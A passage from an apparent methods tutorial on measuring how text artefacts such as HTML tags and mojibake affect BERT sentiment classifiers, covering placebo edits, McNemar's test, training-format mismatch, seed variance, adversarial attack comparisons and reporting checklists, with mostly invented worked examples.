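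Du also tested adding missing passages and deleting irrelevant ones, separately and together. In 89 of 1,190 failures, only the combination corrected the answer. A review with both tags and mojibake therefore needs four versions: raw, with only the tags repaired, with only the mojibake repaired, and with both repaired. Testing each repair only on its own could miss an effect that requires both.

Suppose that in the invented corpus the placebo flips 15 of the 1,000 predictions, including 7 that the repair also flips. Then 11 predictions flip only under the repair and 8 flip only under the placebo. McNemar's test on those 19 reviews gives a p-value of about 0.65, so the 1.8% instability could be little more than the classifier's ordinary sensitivity to edits.

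If a model chooses its answers partly at random, the tester should also run the unchanged text several times to measure random variation. The placebo is still needed. Yang and colleagues found 14 combinations of edit, question and model in which the edit had more effect than random variation, but in 12 of them its effect was not significantly larger than that of a paraphrase.

Two further edits check the test itself. Replacing "wonderful" with "awful" in a one-line review should flip the prediction. Adding a second space between two words should not flip any of BERT's predictions, because its tokeniser discards the extra space. If a prediction does flip after the space is added, the software has an error.

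A placebo must also preserve the reviewer's opinion. Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 edits made by one language model and approved by another, and found that 94 kept the correct label. An error rate of 6% could obscure a flip rate of 1.8%, so a script or a human reader should check the placebo edits.

*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) uses a weaker check. It compares the number of correct answers before and after supposedly neutral additions to a prompt, and the differences for 26 models centre near zero. The paper acknowledges that individual additions could still be biased. A sentiment classifier might fail this check even with neutral edits, because it has many more correct predictions to break than wrong ones to fix. The numbers of predictions that a placebo edit fixes and breaks are therefore a better baseline for evaluating a repair than the equal split that McNemar's test assumes.

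Counting flipped predictions also misses changes too small to cross the decision threshold. When Yang and colleagues changed male biographies to female ones, a model's log-odds of "professor" over "nurse" fell by about 0.5. The swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more predictions than a paraphrase did, because most biographies were far from the threshold. A tester should therefore record how much each edit moves the gap between the labels' raw scores, and in which direction.

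### Training and testing on both versions

A frozen model was trained on text in one format, so a repair that improves the text can still create a mismatch with the training data. Training one classifier on raw reviews and another on repaired ones, then testing each on both versions, gives four combinations of training and test data. The two training sets must contain the same reviews, and both classifiers need the same amount of tuning.

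Miyajiwala and colleagues supply real numbers for the calculation. These are BERT's accuracies on SST-2 when the cleaning also removed stop words.

| Trained on | Tested on raw text | Tested on cleaned text |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 90.94% | 81.79% |
| Cleaned text | 86.82% | 84.11% |

With only the model trained on raw text, a tester would conclude that cleaning costs 9.2 points. Training on cleaned text recovers 2.3 of them, so part of the loss came from the mismatch. Averaged over both directions, the mismatch costs

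[(90.94 + 84.11) − (81.79 + 86.82)] / 2 = 3.2 points.

Both models score lower on the cleaned test sentences, by an average of 5.9 points. The deleted words evidently helped even the model trained without them. Deleting words normalises the text rather than repairing it, so these figures illustrate the method but don't estimate the effect of artefacts.

Repairing tags could instead produce equal accuracy in both matched cells and lower accuracy in the mixed ones. The tags would then do no harm as long as the training and test formats agreed.

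Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which are controlled by a number called a seed. Scores can vary much more between seeds on a robustness test than on an ordinary one. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT on MNLI with three seeds. With one of their training methods, the standard deviation was 0.15 points on the ordinary test set but 2.87 on HANS, a set built to catch models that rely on overlapping words.

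A tester should train with several seeds and use the same ones for the original and repaired versions of the corpus. Suppose five seeds give gains from repair of 0.6, −0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4 points. The mean is 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.9. Reporting only the third seed would make the repair look much better than it is.

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes variation between runs from variation due to drawing new test items. McNemar's test on one trained classifier accounts only for the second.

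### Attacking both versions

To measure the effect on robustness, the tester runs the same attack on the raw and repaired versions. The main comparison uses only the reviews that the classifier labels correctly in both versions (899 in the example). Otherwise the two success rates would have different denominators, 905 and 911, and would cover partly different reviews.

Suppose an attack on 899 reviews succeeds on both the raw and repaired versions of 410, on only the raw version of 90, and on only the repaired version of 50. The success rate is 55.6% on raw text (500 reviews) and 51.2% on repaired text (460 reviews). McNemar's test on the 140 reviews where the outcomes differ gives a p-value of about 0.001. In this example, the artefacts make the classifier easier to attack, although repairing them had no clear effect on its ordinary accuracy.

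The restriction excludes the 18 reviews whose labels changed before the attack, which the artefacts may have affected most. The tester should report these reviews separately, along with the share of all 1,000 reviews that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack.

Both versions of a review need the same attack budget. If the budget is a percentage, the tester can convert it to a number of edits using the repaired review's word count and apply that number to both versions. The attack should also skip tags when it ranks words. Comparing success after 250, 500 and 1,000 queries shows whether the difference between the versions depends on where the search stops.

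Even with equal budgets, an artefact could lead the attack to choose different words. To check for this, the tester can take the word changes that succeeded on the raw review and apply them to the repaired one. If they no longer flip the label, the artefact probably weakened the prediction. If they still flip it, but the attack on the repaired review didn't find them, the artefact probably affected the search.

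### Separate artefacts and comparable reviews

Combining all the artefacts can hide opposite effects. Suppose each of the 18 flipped reviews had only one kind of damage.

| Artefact repaired | Fixes | Breaks | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | 11 | 1 | 0.006 |
| Mojibake | 1 | 5 | 0.22 |
| Both together | 12 | 6 | 0.24 |

Removing tags clearly helps in this example, but the improvement doesn't show in the combined figure. The tester has to choose the groups before looking at the results and correct for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by that number. With two tests, the threshold is 2.5%, and the result for tags is still significant.

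The raw and repaired versions of a review differ only in the damage. When the tester compares different reviews, for example to find out whether tags cause more flips than mojibake, the two groups may also differ in length and in the classifier's confidence. The tester should therefore compare reviews that are similar in both. This also helps prevent a gap like the earlier one between 52% and 42% from arising just because the groups contain different mixes of reviews.

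When testers match reviews on the classifier's confidence, they should use its scores on the repaired versions. If they used the raw scores, an artefact that lowered the classifier's confidence in a review would also change which reviews that review was compared with, and the result would miss part of the artefact's effect.

### Messy text in deployment

Repairing the test reviews may seem to make the evaluation less realistic, because deployed classifiers receive messy text. Biderman and colleagues recommend testing models in realistic settings, and Miyajiwala and colleagues justify their mismatched formats by noting that developers can create such mismatches unknowingly.

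The artefacts in an old corpus may differ from those in the text a deployed model receives. For example, a company that collects reviews through its own app may never receive a `<br />` tag. The test can be run in three versions, each for a different question.

| Test text | Question |
|---|---|
| Raw | How well does the classifier handle this stored file? |
| Repaired | How well does it handle what the reviewers wrote? |
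| Repaired, with realistic noise added | How well will it handle the text it receives in use? |

To make the third version, the tester adds each kind of damage to the repaired reviews at the rate found in recent incoming text. Adding it to the raw reviews would damage some of them twice. If the company cleans incoming text before classifying it, the test should include that step.

The report should define the noise exactly. *perturber* (2026) points out that "typos" can mean different edits in two robustness studies, because researchers keep writing their own versions. The paper describes a program with 68 named edits that researchers can cite and reuse. Shared names make studies easier to compare but don't make the edits realistic, so the tester still needs the rates from incoming text.

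A classifier may score well on raw reviews and worse on repaired ones, for instance because it uses tags as a cue. Averaging the two scores would hide the difference, so the report should give both.

### What to report

Readers can't check any of these comparisons without the exact text the model received, and a description such as "standard settings" is not enough. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain a widely used program for testing language models, cite evidence that even the white space in a prompt can significantly change a score. In their own test, changing the prompt style widened the gap between two models on a set of science questions from 6.6 to 29.6 points. Those styles differed in much more than white space, so the figures don't measure the effect of a stray space.

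A report on artefacts and robustness should include:

- the corpus version, with its source, its split into training and test sets, and a checksum (a short code that changes if the file does)
- the cleaning code, with the order of the rules and the number of reviews that each one changed
- the tokeniser, with its version, its treatment of capitals, its length limit and the number of reviews it cut short
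- the exact inputs, meaning the raw, repaired, placebo and attacked texts, or the scripts that recreate them if the corpus licence forbids copying
- the exclusions, counted by label and reason, including reviews that the model got wrong before the attack
- the training seeds and the attack's limits on queries and edits
- the output for every example, including the raw scores.

The last item lets other researchers recalculate the results or apply a different statistical test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) comes with the raw scores of 19 models on every test item, so readers can reproduce its tables without rerunning the models.

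The records for the earlier example, a review with 490 tokens of text and twelve tags, might look like this. The results are invented, and the correct label is positive.

| Version | Tokens | Cut short? | Probability of positive | Prediction | Result of attack | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 538 | Yes | 0.46 | Negative | Excluded | 0 |
| Placebo (`----` for each tag) | 538 | Yes | 0.48 | Negative | Excluded | 0 |
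| Repaired | 490 | No | 0.71 | Positive | Succeeded | 640 |

A summary would count this review as one fix, but the full records also suggest why the classifier failed. The placebo has no tags but is as long as the raw version, and it gets the same wrong label, so the length limit probably caused the error by cutting off the end of the review.
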